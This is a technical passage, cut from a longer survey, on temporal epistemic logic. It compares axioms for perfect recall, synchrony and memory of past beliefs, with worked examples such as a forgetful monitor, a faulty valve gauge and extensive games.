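To prove that KT3 is enough, Halpern and colleagues start with any formula that the axioms do not refute and build a system with perfect recall in which the formula is true at some point. They label each point with a maximal consistent set of formulas from a finite stock. The agent's local state is the list of everything it has known so far, without consecutive repetitions, so perfect recall holds by construction. The hard part is supplying enough runs. If the agent is not supposed to know χ at some point, the system must contain another point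 where χ is false and the agent has the same list, which requires a whole matching past. KT3 ensures such a past can be built one step at a time. In the synchronous case, the lists keep their repetitions and KT2 is enough.

The table also shows that requiring a unique initial state does not by itself make any more formulas in this language valid. Adding the same new initial state to the front of every run gives a system with a unique initial state, and this system keeps synchrony and perfect recall if the old one had them. Any formula true somewhere in the old system is still true there in the new one. X and U look only forward, and K does not lead from a later point to the new initial state, because each agent's local state in it occurs at no other time.

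A similar construction works for synchrony. It adds the time to every local state. For each point and each time, it also adds a run that reaches a copy of that point at that time, after arbitrary filler, and then continues as before. If the agent considered possible a point at another time, it now considers possible a copy of that point at the present time. The copies have the same futures as the originals, so they satisfy the same formulas. But the filler gives them pasts that need not match, so the construction can destroy perfect recall. This is why synchrony changes the valid formulas for agents with perfect recall, but not for agents in general.

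### An axiom without "until"

Some logics describe how a situation develops one event at a time, so they have only next-step operators. KT3 is not available in these logics. The conditions equivalent to perfect recall don't help directly either, because they refer to whole histories or to points arbitrarily far back. Witzel therefore looks for a condition that involves only single steps.

Suppose that at (r, n+1) the agent considers (r′, n′) possible. Witzel's condition requires at least one of the following:

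- (i) At (r, n), the agent already considered (r′, n′) possible.
- (ii) At (r, n), it considered the preceding point (r′, n′−1) possible.
- (iii) At (r, n+1), it also considers (r′, n′−1) possible.

In case (i), the agent may have noticed neither an event nor the passage of time. In case (ii), it allows for one event having occurred, though it may not know which. Case (iii) covers an agent that thinks several events may have occurred when there was only one. Such an agent must be unable to notice some of them, so it should also consider the intermediate points possible. The observer that records only changes provides an example of each:

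| Step | Point considered possible afterwards | Case |
|---|---|---|
| (s, 0) to (s, 1) | (r, 0) | (i): it was already possible at (s, 0) |
| (r, 1) to (r, 2) | (q, 3) | (ii): (q, 2) was possible at (r, 1) |
| (r, 1) to (r, 2) | (q, 5) | (iii): (q, 4) is also possible at (r, 2) |

Written for runs, the corresponding axiom is:

Kp ∧ K X p ∧ X K X p → X K p

This is KT2 with two extra assumptions. Besides knowing that p will be true next, the agent must know p now, and at the next moment it must know that p will be true one moment later. These three assumptions make p true at all points covered by (i), (ii) and (iii) respectively. If every point the agent considers possible at (r, n+1) falls under one of these cases, the agent knows p there. If one of these points does not, letting p be true at exactly the points the assumptions require makes the assumptions true and the conclusion false. In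 Witzel's own models a history can continue in several ways, so there is one such formula for each event.

For knowledge, this condition is equivalent to perfect recall. Suppose Witzel's condition holds and (r, n+1) matches (r′, n′). As long as only case (iii) applies, one can step back along r′ through points that match (r, n+1). Since r′ has a beginning, case (i) or (ii) must eventually apply, and either gives a point of r′, no later than n′, that matches (r, n). Repeating the argument for earlier times in r gives condition (d).

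For the converse, condition (c) leaves three possibilities. If (r, n) matches (r′, n′), that is case (i). Otherwise, (r, n) matches (r′, l) for some l < n′, and (r, n+1) matches (r′, k) for every k with l < k ≤ n′. If l = n′−1, that is case (ii). If l is smaller, then (r, n+1) matches (r′, n′−1), which is case (iii). The equivalence of (c) and (d) depends on S5 and can fail for beliefs.

Witzel also concludes, from a general theorem by Sahlqvist, that the axiom is complete when added to the standard ones. The monitor is a counterexample. In its system, every "done" point satisfies the same formulas as the next point on its run, and as a result every instance of Witzel's axiom is true. But the following formula is false at (u, 0):

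K *intact* ∧ K X(*done* → *intact*) ∧ X K(*done* ∧ (*intact* → X *intact*)) → X K *intact*

This formula is valid under perfect recall, because in any history the agent considers possible at the next moment, the machine was intact when the agent entered its new local state and has stayed intact since. However, the formula cannot be proved from Witzel's axiom. Sahlqvist's theorem guarantees completeness for all frames that meet the three-case condition, including frames in which time runs in a circle. On those frames one can go back through case (iii) forever without reaching (i) or (ii), so the argument from Witzel's condition to perfect recall does not apply.

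## Axioms that use past-time operators

KT1 and Witzel's axiom are too weak to rule out the forgetful monitor, because no formula built from K, X and U expresses that there has been a test. With past-time operators, P *test* expresses this. Perfect recall means that if the agent knew something, it now knows that it was so, and these operators can express that almost word for word.

French and colleagues give a practical reason for wanting past-time operators. In a knowledge-based program, the conditions of "if" statements are formulas about what an agent knows, and an implementation replaces them with tests on the agent's local state. Such a program may have several implementations or none. It has exactly one implementation if the system is synchronous and the conditions refer only to the present and the past.

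### One step back

The axiom for synchronous systems is:

Y K p → K Y p

Under the axiom Y K p → K Y p, an agent that knew p a moment ago now knows that p was true a moment ago. The clock agent violates this axiom at (r, 2). It knew at (r, 1) that the lamp was lit, so Y K *lit* is true at (r, 2). But at (r, 2) it considers (s, 2) possible, and the lamp was not lit at (s, 1), so K Y *lit* is false.

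The axiom corresponds to the same condition as KT2 (K X p → X K p), which is that if (r, n+1) matches (r′, n′), then n′ > 0 and (r, n) matches (r′, n′−1).

Suppose a frame meets this condition and Y K p is true at (r, n+1). Then the agent knows p at (r, n). Every point it considers possible at (r, n+1) has a predecessor that it considers possible at (r, n), so p is true at that predecessor. Therefore K Y p is true at (r, n+1).

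Now suppose the axiom is valid on a frame and (r, n+1) matches (r′, n′). Let p be true at exactly the points that match (r, n). Then Y K p is true at (r, n+1), so Y p must be true at (r′, n′). This point therefore has a predecessor that matches (r, n).

Both axioms are therefore valid on exactly the synchronous frames with perfect recall. Each can also be derived from the other. The derivations use two facts about X and Y: p is equivalent to X Y p, and Y X p implies p. KT2 follows from the past-time axiom like this:

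1. With X p in place of p, the axiom becomes Y K X p → K Y X p.
2. Since Y X p implies p, it follows that Y K X p → K p.
3. This is true at every time, including the next moment, so X Y K X p → X K p.
4. X Y K X p is equivalent to K X p, which gives KT2.

In the other direction, substituting Y p for p in KT2 gives K p → X K Y p. If the agent knew p a moment ago, then X K Y p was true then, so K Y p is true now. In synchronous systems, the converse axiom, K Y p → Y K p, is likewise equivalent to KT5, the axiom for agents that do not learn. Without synchrony, it is weaker than KT5, because K Y p is false whenever the agent considers it possible that the time is 0.

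The axiom forces an agent to know the time only because Y p is false at time 0. If the second Y is replaced with the weak "yesterday", which is true of every formula at time 0, an agent that is always in the same local state satisfies the axiom. The same agent violates the original version at time 1, where Y K *true* is true but K Y *true* is false, because the agent still considers it possible that the time is 0.

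### Any number of steps back

The observer that records only changes in the lamp also violates Y K p → K Y p. At (r, 2) it knew a moment ago that the lamp was lit, but it also considers (r, 3) possible, where the flash was two moments ago. It still knows that there has been a flash. An axiom for agents without a clock should therefore require them to remember what they knew, but not when they knew it:

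P K p → K P p

If the agent knows p now or knew it earlier, then it knows that p is true now or was true earlier.

This formula translates condition (d) almost literally. The first P refers to a time k in one history, and the second to the matching time k′ in the other.

- Suppose (d) holds and P K p is true at (r, n). Then the agent knows p at (r, k) for some k ≤ n. If it considers (r′, n′) possible at (r, n), then by (d) some point of r′ no later than n′ matches (r, k). Since p is true at that point, P p is true at (r′, n′).
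- Suppose (d) fails. Then there are matching points (r, n) and (r′, n′) and a time k ≤ n such that (r, k) matches no point of r′ up to time n′. Let p be true at exactly the points that match (r, k). Then P K p is true at (r, n). But P p is false at (r′, n′), so K P p is false at (r, n).

The formula is therefore valid on exactly the frames with perfect recall, synchronous or not. It also rules out the monitor without needing a specially chosen proposition. At (w, 2), P K *test* is true because the monitor knew one moment earlier that the display read "test". But K P *test* is false because the monitor now considers (u, 1) possible, and there has been no test in run u.

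KT1, K G p → G K p, has the same frame condition, but in a language without past-time operators it was too weak. Once P is available, KT1 and the new axiom are interderivable. To get the new axiom from KT1:

1. If p is true now, then it will always be the case that p was true at some time, so p → G P p. Hence K p → K G P p.
2. KT1, with P p in place of p, gives K G P p → G K P p. Hence K p → G K P p.
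3. If P K p is true, then G K P p was true at the time when the agent knew p, so K P p is true now.

To get KT1 back:

1. With G p in place of p, the new axiom becomes P K G p → K P G p.
2. P G p implies p, because something that was going to be true always is true now. Hence P K G p → K p.
3. If K G p is true now, then P K G p is true now and at all later times. So K p is true at all those times, which is G K p.

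KT1 lacked suitable formulas to substitute for p. KT3 avoids this problem by starting from the earlier moment and describing a whole course of events that the agent considers possible, forward through two periods of knowledge. With P, a much shorter formula is enough, because it can start from the later moment and refer to the past.

### What is known about completeness

Corresponding to the right condition does not make an axiom complete, as KT1 showed. Halpern and colleagues discuss completeness for a longer past-time axiom that uses the operator S, "since". The formula φ S ψ is true at (r, n) if ψ is true at (r, m) for some m ≤ n, and φ is true at every later point of r up to and including (r, n). Their axiom is:

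(Kφ) S (Kψ) → K((Kφ) S (Kψ))

If the agent once knew ψ and has known φ ever since, then it knows that this is so.

The axiom is valid under perfect recall by condition (b), which lets one divide any two indistinguishable histories into the same number of matching blocks. Suppose the agent knew ψ in one block of the actual history and has known φ since. Because an agent knows the same things at matching points, in any history it considers possible it knew ψ throughout the corresponding block and φ in all later blocks. Replacing S with U turns the axiom into KT4, the axiom for agents that do not learn, so Halpern and colleagues see it as clearly expressing how perfect recall and no learning mirror each other.

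They also state that methods like their own can show that this axiom, together with the usual axioms for knowledge and past time, is complete for systems with perfect recall, but they do not give the proof. French and colleagues credit the past-time axiom for perfect recall to van der Meyden, but the completeness theorem in the 1994 paper is for a language with X and U.

The axiom with "since" implies the shorter one. When φ is always true, the "since" axiom reduces to P Kψ → K P Kψ, and K P Kψ implies K P ψ. Both axioms correspond to perfect recall when time starts at 0, but when time has no beginning, the shorter axiom does not imply the one with "since".

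Suppose a signal has been alternating between red and green forever. At time 0 it goes dark and stays dark. In one run its last colour was red, and in another it was green. An observer's local state contains only the present colour, so at time 0 the observer has forgotten the last colour. P K p → K P p is still valid because condition (d) holds, since every point has both red and green points before it and an earlier state in one run therefore always has a match in the other. The axiom with "since" fails, because (K *dark*) S (K *red*) is true at time 0 in the first run and false in the second.

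All the usual axioms for knowledge and time are valid in this example, except the one requiring a first moment. Any derivation of the longer axiom from the shorter one must therefore use the first-moment axiom. This fits the proof that (d) implies (a), which is an induction starting from time 0.

Mikulás, Reynolds and French (2009), in *Axiomatizations for temporal epistemic logic with perfect recall over linear time*, study other orders of time, with both past and future operators:

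| Order of time | Result for perfect recall |
|---|---|
| Any linear order | sound and complete axioms |
| The rational numbers | sound and complete axioms |
| The integers | proposed axioms, without a completeness proof |
| The real numbers | proposed axioms, without a completeness proof |
| Uniform flows | no finite set of axioms is enough |

In a uniform flow, time may follow any linear order, but the agents have common knowledge of which one. The list does not include the natural numbers, which most work on runs and points uses. In the rational and real numbers, no moment has a next or previous one, so axioms that use X and Y would have nothing to refer to.

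### Knowing the time and the starting point

Axioms need past-time operators to express that agents know the time or that all runs begin in the same state. The formula ¬Y *true*, abbreviated *first*, is true only at time 0. Then Y *first* is true only at time 1, Y Y *first* only at time 2, and so on.

Halpern and colleagues point out that in a synchronous system, the agent knows whichever of these formulas is true. This gives one axiom for each time, such as Y *first* → K Y *first*. Together these axioms correspond to synchrony, since an agent that satisfies all of them can never confuse two times.

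The axioms are not complete, however, because they cannot prove the earlier inference about two propositions that have both been true at exactly the even times. A proof can use only finitely many of the axioms, say those up to time 1,000. These are all valid for agents that know the time up to 1,000 and then lose count. But the inference fails for such agents, because they later cannot tell even times from odd ones.

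French and colleagues solve the problem with two inference rules. One of them, SYNC, permits inferring α → Kβ from α → β if α and β share no simple propositions. In that case, α can guarantee β only through what it implies about the time, and the agent knows the time. In the example, α is "x is true now and has been true at exactly the even times", and β is "if y has been true at exactly the even times, then y is true now".

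To show that SYNC is sound, suppose α is true at (r, n) and the agent considers possible a point (s, n) where β is false. Combining the old runs in pairs gives a new system, in which each run takes the propositions in α from one old run and those in β from another, and each agent's local state is the pair of its old states. The new system is still synchronous. At time n in the run that combines r and s, α is true and β is false, so α → β is not valid.

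The other rule, AUT, lets a proof introduce an auxiliary clock. The clock is a finite automaton that moves from each state to a fixed next state, so it shows the exact time up to some point and afterwards only the time modulo some number. If one can prove β by assuming that some new propositions behave like such a clock, one can conclude β without the assumption. Neither rule combines temporal and epistemic operators, nor does any axiom in the system. French and colleagues find the completeness proof surprisingly complicated and would like a simpler system.

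A unique initial state needs only an axiom. In the notation used here, with subscripts for two agents who may be the same, it is equivalent to:

P(*first* ∧ Kᵢp) → Kⱼ P(*first* ∧ p)

Under this axiom, if one agent knew p at the start, every agent now knows that p was true at the start. This does not require a good memory, because all runs begin in the same state and an agent can therefore know something at time 0 only if it is true at the start of every run. The clock agent satisfies the axiom even though it forgets the flash.

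With a unique initial state, one can also express that p is true somewhere in the system, using the formula P(*first* ∧ L¬G¬p). Here P and *first* pick out the start of the present run, L leads from there to the start of some run, and ¬G¬ leads forward to a point where p is true.

French and colleagues prove completeness separately for synchrony and for a unique initial state. They leave perfect recall, no learning and combinations of these properties for later work.

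### Models in which points can have several pasts

A point in a run has at most one predecessor, and every run has a first moment. Some logics start from more general models and must impose such conditions separately. *Logics of Temporal-Epistemic Actions* (Renne, Sack and Yap, 2014) studies models of points with arbitrary links for "one moment earlier" and "considers possible". Events change the model and can add new moments. Because these events describe the future, the language has an operator for yesterday but none for tomorrow, so the axiom for perfect recall has to be about the past.

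The table below lists some of their conditions on models. Y p is true at a point if p is true at one of its immediate predecessors.

| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Uniqueness of the past: no point has two immediate predecessors | Y p → ¬Y¬p |
| Knowledge of the past: if there was an earlier moment, the agent knows this | Y *true* → K Y *true* |
| Knowledge of the initial time: if there was none, the agent knows this | *first* → K *first* |
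| Perfect recall | Y K p → K Y p |

Renne and colleagues also define synchronicity, which means that every history has a finite length and the agent is never wrong or unsure about how many steps have passed. Another condition, persistence of facts, requires simple propositions to keep their truth values over time. The lamp example violates this condition because *lit* is true at time 1 and false at time 2.

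Perfect recall implies knowledge of the past, which follows by letting p be a formula that is always true. If accessibility relations are equivalence relations, perfect recall also implies knowledge of the initial time. If an agent at time 0 considered a later point possible, then by symmetry it would consider time 0 possible at that later point. But knowledge of the past requires the agent to know at the later point that there was an earlier moment, and time 0 has no earlier moment.

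Renne and colleagues do not require equivalence relations, because their models also cover belief. Their condition for perfect recall only restricts points with predecessors, so an agent can satisfy it while mistakenly believing at time 0 that the time is 3. Knowledge of the initial time rules out this mistake. In models where every point has a single finite past, perfect recall and knowledge of the initial time together imply synchronicity. If the agent considers y possible at x, perfect recall lets us step back from both points together until we reach the first moment of x's history, and knowledge of the initial time then ensures that we have also reached the first moment of y's history.

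### Memory of past knowledge in games

*Memory and perfect recall in extensive games* (Bonanno, 2004) uses temporal logic to split Kuhn's idea of perfect recall in game theory into two properties, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions. It gives axioms for perfect recall based on these properties.

Memory of past knowledge requires a player to remember at every position what she knew at earlier positions. Here "earlier" excludes the present position. Since Y P p means that p was true at some time before now, one can write the requirement as:

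Y P K p → K Y P K p

If P replaced both occurrences of Y P, the formula would become P K p → K P K p, which is equivalent to P K p → K P p. The first implies the second because whatever the player knows is true. The converse follows by substituting K p for p, since the player knows what she knows. These steps rely on the logic of knowledge, and Bonanno treats memory of past beliefs in a separate paper.

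Excluding the present forces the player to know how many moves there have been. Suppose she cannot distinguish a position after three moves from a position after two. What she knew after two moves in the first history, she must have known after at most one move in the second. What she knew after one move in the first, she must have known at the start of the second. What she knew at the start of the first then has no counterpart in the second, because nothing comes before the start. The strict version therefore has the same frame condition as Y K p → K Y p, while the version with P alone also allows players who don't know how many moves there have been.

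This explains much of the main result in *A characterization of von Neumann games in terms of memory*. A von Neumann game is one in which any two positions in the same information set come after the same number of moves. Bonanno asks when a player's information sets can be extended from her own moves to all positions so that she has memory of past knowledge. He proves that this is possible for all players if and only if the game is a von Neumann game and each player remembers at her own moves what she knew at her earlier moves.

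Suppose Ann can pass the turn to Bob directly or to Carol, who then passes it to Bob, and Bob cannot tell which happened. Bob moves only once, so he satisfies Kuhn's condition. But the two positions in his information set come after one move and two moves, so no extension gives him memory of past knowledge in Bonanno's sense. If "earlier" included the present, such an extension would exist, because Bob could be unaware at Carol's position that Ann had moved.

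When a game meets both of Bonanno's conditions, one can fill in the missing information by working backwards. If a player cannot distinguish two positions at her own move, one makes their predecessors indistinguishable to her as well, and so on back to the start. This never merges two of her original information sets, because if one of two such predecessors is a position where she moves, her memory at her own moves guarantees that the other is in the same information set.

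The forgetful player who chooses left or right twice has memory of past knowledge but not memory of past actions. Both positions in the second information set follow the same starting position, so at the second choice the player still knows everything known at the first, but doesn't know which option they chose. In temporal logic, a similar requirement for actions is P a → K P a, where a is true just after the player takes a certain action. Because the left side has no K, the player must remember the action even if it never appeared in a local state. The logging agent with the switch violates this formula.

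In *Perfect Recall*, Ritzberger divides the condition differently. In an extensive game, a choice belongs to a particular information set, so "left after seeing heads" and "left after seeing tails" are different choices. A player who remembers her choices therefore also remembers what she knew when she made them. Ritzberger shows that one can define perfect recall in terms of choices, without mentioning information sets.

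When information sets are included, Ritzberger divides perfect recall into three requirements: the information sets have an order, the player has a memory, and she cannot deduce anything further from her own past choices. The forgetful player fails the third requirement, because anyone who knew the first choice could work out the present position.

The ordering requirement fails if, for example, an examiner asks two questions in random order and the candidate cannot tell which comes first. Each question's information set then contains one position before the other question and one after it. Ritzberger concludes that rationality alone does not imply perfect recall, because it does not guarantee that the information sets are ordered. Once they are ordered, Ritzberger concludes, one can argue that rationality does imply perfect recall.

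## Perfect recall when beliefs can be false

For knowledge, the axioms P K p → K P p and P K p → K P K p are equivalent. An agent that knows it once knew p also knows that p was once true, because nobody can know a falsehood. For belief this step is not available, so the two axioms make different demands when B replaces K:

- P B p → B P p: if the agent believes p now or believed it earlier, it now believes that p is or was true. Such an agent stands by its past beliefs.
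- P B p → B P B p: if the agent believes p now or believed it earlier, it now believes that it does or did believe p. Such an agent remembers its past beliefs.

Someone who says "I thought the valve was closed, but it never was" remembers a past belief without standing by it.

### A faulty gauge

In run f, a valve is open the whole time, but its gauge is stuck and reads "closed". At time 1, an engineer sends a message that the gauge is faulty and the valve has been open all along. In run g, the valve is closed the whole time, the gauge works, and the engineer sends no message. The agent logs everything it sees. It trusts the gauge until the engineer contradicts it, and then it trusts the engineer.

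| Point | Valve | What the agent observes | Its information set for belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| (f, 0) | open | gauge reads "closed" | (g, 0) |
| (g, 0) | closed | gauge reads "closed" | (g, 0) |
| (f, 1) | open | correction | (f, 1) |
| (g, 1) | closed | no correction | (g, 1) |

From time 1 on, the agent considers only the actual point possible. Its beliefs satisfy KD45 throughout, so they are consistent and the agent always knows what they are.

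At (f, 1), P B *closed* is true because the agent believed at time 0 that the valve was closed. But the agent now considers only (f, 1) possible, and P *closed* is false there, so B P *closed* is false, meaning the agent no longer believes that the valve was closed at time 0.

The agent does remember the belief, because P B *closed* is true at (f, 1) and the agent considers only that point possible, so B P B *closed* is true too. The same argument works for any formula, at every point where the agent considers exactly the actual point possible. The only other point is (f, 0), where the agent believes just what it would believe at (g, 0), and nothing came earlier. P B p → B P B p is therefore valid on this frame.

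### Why the belief version of KT2 forbids the correction

KT2, the axiom K X p → X K p, becomes B X p → X B p. At (f, 0) the agent believes that the valve will be closed at the next moment, because the valve is closed at that moment in run g. At (f, 1) the agent does not believe that the valve is closed. So at (f, 0), B X *closed* is true but X B *closed* is false, and the axiom fails.

As with knowledge, the axiom requires every point the agent now considers possible to follow one it considered possible a moment ago. At (f, 0) the agent considers only (g, 0) possible, whose only successor is (g, 1). If the agent obeys the axiom, its information set when the correction arrives must therefore either contain only (g, 1) or be empty. If the set is empty, the agent's beliefs are inconsistent. Otherwise, the agent still believes that the valve is closed, and it also believes that no correction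 has arrived, since none arrives in run g.

The one-step past axiom Y B p → B Y p has the same effect. The derivations that link it to KT2 for knowledge do not use the truth axiom, so they also work for belief.

An agent can still learn under these axioms. Suppose the agent had not fully trusted the reading and had considered both (f, 0) and (g, 0) possible. The correction would then only have ruled out run g, and B X p → X B p would hold. The axiom suits an agent that rules out possibilities only on conclusive evidence, but not one that acts on defaults, such as trusting a gauge.

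Dropping the requirement that the agent keep track of time doesn't help. The belief version of KT1, B G p → G B p, corresponds to the same condition as P B p → B P p and makes some errors permanent. A formula is stable if it stays true once it is true. According to *Linear Temporal Justification Logics with Past Operators* (2018), KT1 implies that an agent that knows a stable formula will always know it. The same reasoning applies to belief. Every formula of the form P p is stable, so an agent that obeyed B G p → G B p and once believed that the valve had been closed would always believe it, whatever the engineer told it.

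### Remembered beliefs follow from perfect recall of knowledge

The valve agent keeps a complete log, so it has perfect recall in the ordinary sense, defined by its local states. This is enough for it to remember its beliefs, given the two principles linking knowledge and belief that Friedman and Halpern adopt, Kφ → Bφ and Bφ → KBφ:

1. The agent knows what it believes, so P B p → P K B p.
2. With B p in place of p, the axiom P K p → K P p becomes P K B p → K P B p.
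3. The agent believes what it knows, so K P B p → B P B p.

Together these steps give P B p → B P B p. By the same argument, the agent remembers what it did not believe, because under these principles it also knows what it does not believe. Deriving P B p → B P p this way would require B p → K p in the first step, which would make every belief knowledge.

### What memory requires of earlier information sets

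Let I(r, n) be the agent's information set for belief at (r, n). Each axiom below is valid on exactly the frames where the condition next to it holds for every point (r, n), every time k ≤ n and every point (r′, n′) in I(r, n).

| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| P B p → B P p | Some point of r′ no later than n′ is in I(r, k) |
| P B p → B P B p | There is a time k′ ≤ n′ for which I(r′, k′) is a subset of I(r, k) |
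| P ¬B p → B P ¬B p | Every point in I(r, k) is also in I(r′, k′) for some k′ ≤ n′ |

To see why memory of past belief requires a subset, let p be true at exactly the points in I(r, k). The agent believed p at time k, so P B p must be true at (r′, n′) by the axiom. The agent therefore believed p at some time k′ in that history, so I(r′, k′) contains only points of I(r, k). Conversely, if I(r′, k′) is a subset of I(r, k), the agent believed at (r′, k′) everything it believed at (r, k), and perhaps more.

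Memory of past non-belief gives a condition in the other direction. If p is false only at z, where z is any point in I(r, k), then the agent did not believe p at (r, k). So in every history it now considers possible, there must be a time k′ at which it did not believe p, and hence considered z possible. The time k′ may differ for different z.

An agent without introspection could therefore remember all its past beliefs while overestimating how certain it used to be. KD45 excludes this because, as Witzel points out, any two information sets that overlap are identical if accessibility is transitive and Euclidean. Under KD45 no information set is empty, so a subset I(r′, k′) of I(r, k) overlaps it and must be equal to it. The condition for past non-belief also produces an overlap. Both axioms therefore require that each information set the agent has had so far also occurred in every history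 it now considers possible.

An introspective agent that stands by its past beliefs also remembers them. Substituting B p for p in P B p → B P p gives P B B p → B P B p. Positive introspection gives P B p → P B B p, so P B p → B P B p follows. The converse fails because the valve agent remembers its past beliefs but does not stand by all of them.

### Recall of experience and history consistency

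The two uses of memory that Witzel finds in conditions (a) and (d) lead to two properties of an agent's beliefs.

Recall of experience captures the use of past beliefs. An agent has it if, at every point, its sequence of information sets, with consecutive repetitions removed, is the same as at every point it then considers possible. This is the local-state definition with the agent's beliefs in place of its local state.

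History consistency requires an agent to keep using what it has already ruled out. Every history it considers possible after a step must extend or equal a history it considered possible before the step. Applying this requirement repeatedly gives the condition for P B p → B P p in the table above.

In S5 the two properties coincide, by the equivalence of conditions (a) and (d). The truth axiom is essential for this, since it ensures that the actual history is always among those the agent considers possible. Once beliefs can be false, neither property implies the other. Witzel shows this with small trees in which each history is a sequence of events such as e₁ or e₂e₃:

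| Case | What happens | Recall of experience | History consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | After e₁ the agent excludes e₂, but after e₁e₃ it considers e₂e₃ possible | yes | no |
| (b) | After e₁ it considers e₂ possible, although its beliefs would be different there | no | yes |
| (c) | After e₁ it is certain that it is at e₂e₃, where it would previously have considered only e₂ possible | no | yes |
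| (d) | After e₁ it thinks it is at e₂e₃, although it never considered e₂ possible | no | yes |

The valve agent belongs with case (a). At (f, 1) it considers (f, 1) possible, although it had excluded run f at time 0. It still has recall of experience, because it would have had the same sequence of beliefs at every point it considers possible.

Witzel describes case (a) as a kind of forgetting, since the agent excludes a history and later loses that piece of information. When e₁ occurs first, e₃ does make the agent lose a true belief. But when e₂ occurs first, e₃ makes it give up a false one. After e₂, the agent wrongly believes that e₁ has occurred. After e₂e₃, it has the same beliefs as after e₁e₃, so it considers the actual history e₂e₃ possible again.

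Adding a run h to the valve example shows this. In h, the valve is closed, the gauge works, and the engineer sends the correction by mistake. At (h, 0) the agent considers only (g, 0) possible, and at (h, 1) only (f, 1), so it has replaced a true belief with a false one. History consistency fails at (h, 1) for the same reason as at (f, 1), so the condition does not distinguish the harmful change from the helpful one. Recall of experience holds in both runs because the agent goes through the same beliefs in each.

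Cases (b) and (c) depend on failures of introspection, since accessibility is not transitive in (b) and not Euclidean in (c). Case (d) shows that history consistency can be too weak even without such failures. The agent initially considers the starting point possible, and every history continues from there, so history consistency holds after e₁ whatever the agent then believes. Witzel's three-case condition, which applies to single steps, is stricter. It requires that e₂e₃ was already possible at the start, or that e₂ is possible either at the start or after e₁. None of these is true in case (d), so the agent thinks it has reached the end of a history it never thought could unfold.

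For belief, the axiom for the three-case condition is B p ∧ B X p ∧ X B X p → X B p. Let p mean that no correction is arriving now. At (f, 0) the valve agent believes p and believes that p will be true next, and at (f, 1) it believes that no correction will arrive at time 2. All three assumptions therefore hold at (f, 0), but the conclusion fails because at (f, 1) the agent believes that a correction is arriving. Any surprise of this kind violates the axiom, even when no faulty instrument is involved.

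Witzel concludes that the right definition depends on the situation, and that modelling agents who reconsider their earlier judgements takes a full logic of belief. The case against history consistency seems strong for an agent that may be mistaken. History consistency allows such an agent to exclude the actual run altogether, but the agent can then never consider that run possible again, because any point of the run it considered possible later would have to continue one it considered possible before. Recall of experience leaves open the rule for choosing a new belief after a correction.

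### Recall of experience implies introspection

An agent with recall of experience has positive and negative introspection. If it considers y possible at x, its sequences of information sets at x and y are the same, so their last entries, its information sets at x and y, are also the same. It therefore has the same beliefs at x as at every point it considers possible there. If it believes something at x, it believes at x that it believes it, and if it does not believe something at x, it believes at x that it does not. This makes its accessibility relation transitive and Euclidean.

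The definition does not require the beliefs to be true or even consistent. If the agent is never wrong, the relation is also reflexive, and the agent has knowledge in the S5 sense. The interesting cases are agents like the valve agent, whose beliefs satisfy KD45 but not the truth axiom.

The S5 closure of an accessibility relation is the smallest equivalence relation that contains it. Witzel shows that a KD45 frame has recall of experience if and only if its S5 closure satisfies the three-case condition already used for knowledge. Under KD45, the closure links two points exactly when the agent has the same beliefs at both. An agent therefore has recall of experience if and only if it would have ordinary perfect recall with its beliefs as its local state.

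In the valve example with all three runs, the closure links (f, 0), (g, 0) and (h, 0), because the agent believes the same things at all of them. At time 1, the closure links only (f, 1) and (h, 1). Runs linked at time 1 were also linked at time 0, so the closure satisfies the condition, even though the original relation does not.

Witzel's result also covers introspective agents with inconsistent beliefs, provided that their beliefs never become consistent again, a condition Witzel calls "persistent insanity". Without this condition, the reduction can fail. Suppose that in case (a) the agent considers nothing possible after e₁ or after e₂. Its experience is the same in both histories, but the closure doesn't link e₁ to e₂, because no point is accessible from both. The closure still links e₁e₃ to e₂e₃, so it lacks perfect recall even though the agent has recall of experience.

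### Trees and forests

Whether the three-case condition guarantees recall of experience depends on how histories begin. In a tree, all histories start from one point. A forest consists of several trees, so a set of runs with different first points is a forest. In a forest, the agent may consider points in another tree possible.

On introspective trees, Witzel proves that the three-case condition holds if and only if the agent has recall of experience and history consistency. One can prove the harder direction by starting with a point x and a point y that the agent considers possible at x, and working backwards. Each of the three cases leads to an earlier pair of this kind without skipping a change of belief, until the steps reach the start of the tree. Since y's history begins at that same point, the condition ensures that the agent's beliefs stayed the same along whatever remains of y's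 history.

The valve example becomes a tree if its runs share a first moment, before anyone has set the valve. The agent still has recall of experience and still violates the three-case condition, so on trees the condition is not necessary for recall of experience, though it is sufficient.

Witzel infers from this theorem that the three-case axiom and the introspection axioms together form a complete axiom system for introspective trees with both properties. The forgetful monitor, which was a counterexample for knowledge, also refutes this claim. It satisfies the introspection axioms, and the formula that fails in it is valid under the three-case condition even when B replaces K, because the proof does not use the truth axiom.

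The theorem fails on forests. Suppose a factory copies an old controller's log into a new controller, which takes the log to be its own. In run b, the old controller always considers only the actual point possible. In run a, the new controller believes at every time n, starting from 0, that it is at (b, n+1).

The new controller satisfies the three-case condition. There is nothing to check at time 0, because no step comes before it, and afterwards each point the controller considers possible follows the one it considered possible before. But it lacks recall of experience, because at (a, 0) it has had only one information set, while at (b, 1) it would have had two. It remembers and stands by every belief it has had, but it also remembers one it never had.

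Witzel proves that no formula with only epistemic and next-step operators can define recall of experience on introspective forests, or the combination of recall of experience with history consistency. The proof uses the standard modal logic result that if one can map a frame onto another so that every step in time and every accessibility link has a match in both directions, then every formula valid on the first is valid on the second.

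The controllers provide such a pair of frames. Add a run c that starts at time 0, in which the agent always considers exactly the actual point possible, and let the new controller believe at (a, n) that it is at (c, n). The new controller has recall of experience because its sequence of information sets is the same in a and c. Mapping each point (c, n) to (b, n+1) and every other point to itself gives the original frame, in which recall of experience fails. No formula whose operators refer only to later points and accessible points can be used to distinguish the two frames, since they differ only in what happened before.

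Witzel also shows that on introspective forests that are initially synchronous, the three-case condition is equivalent to having both properties, as it is on trees. A forest is initially synchronous if, whenever an agent at the first moment of one tree considers some point of another tree possible, it also considers that other tree's first moment possible. The new controller violates initial synchrony because at time 0 it considers (b, 1) possible but not (b, 0).

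Past-time operators remove the difficulty, at least for KD45. Besides P B p → B P B p, one needs an axiom against invented memories:

¬P B p → B ¬P B p

One axiom requires an agent that has never believed p to believe that it never has. The new controller violates this axiom at (a, 0) when p is true only at (b, 0), because it has never believed p but believes it once did.

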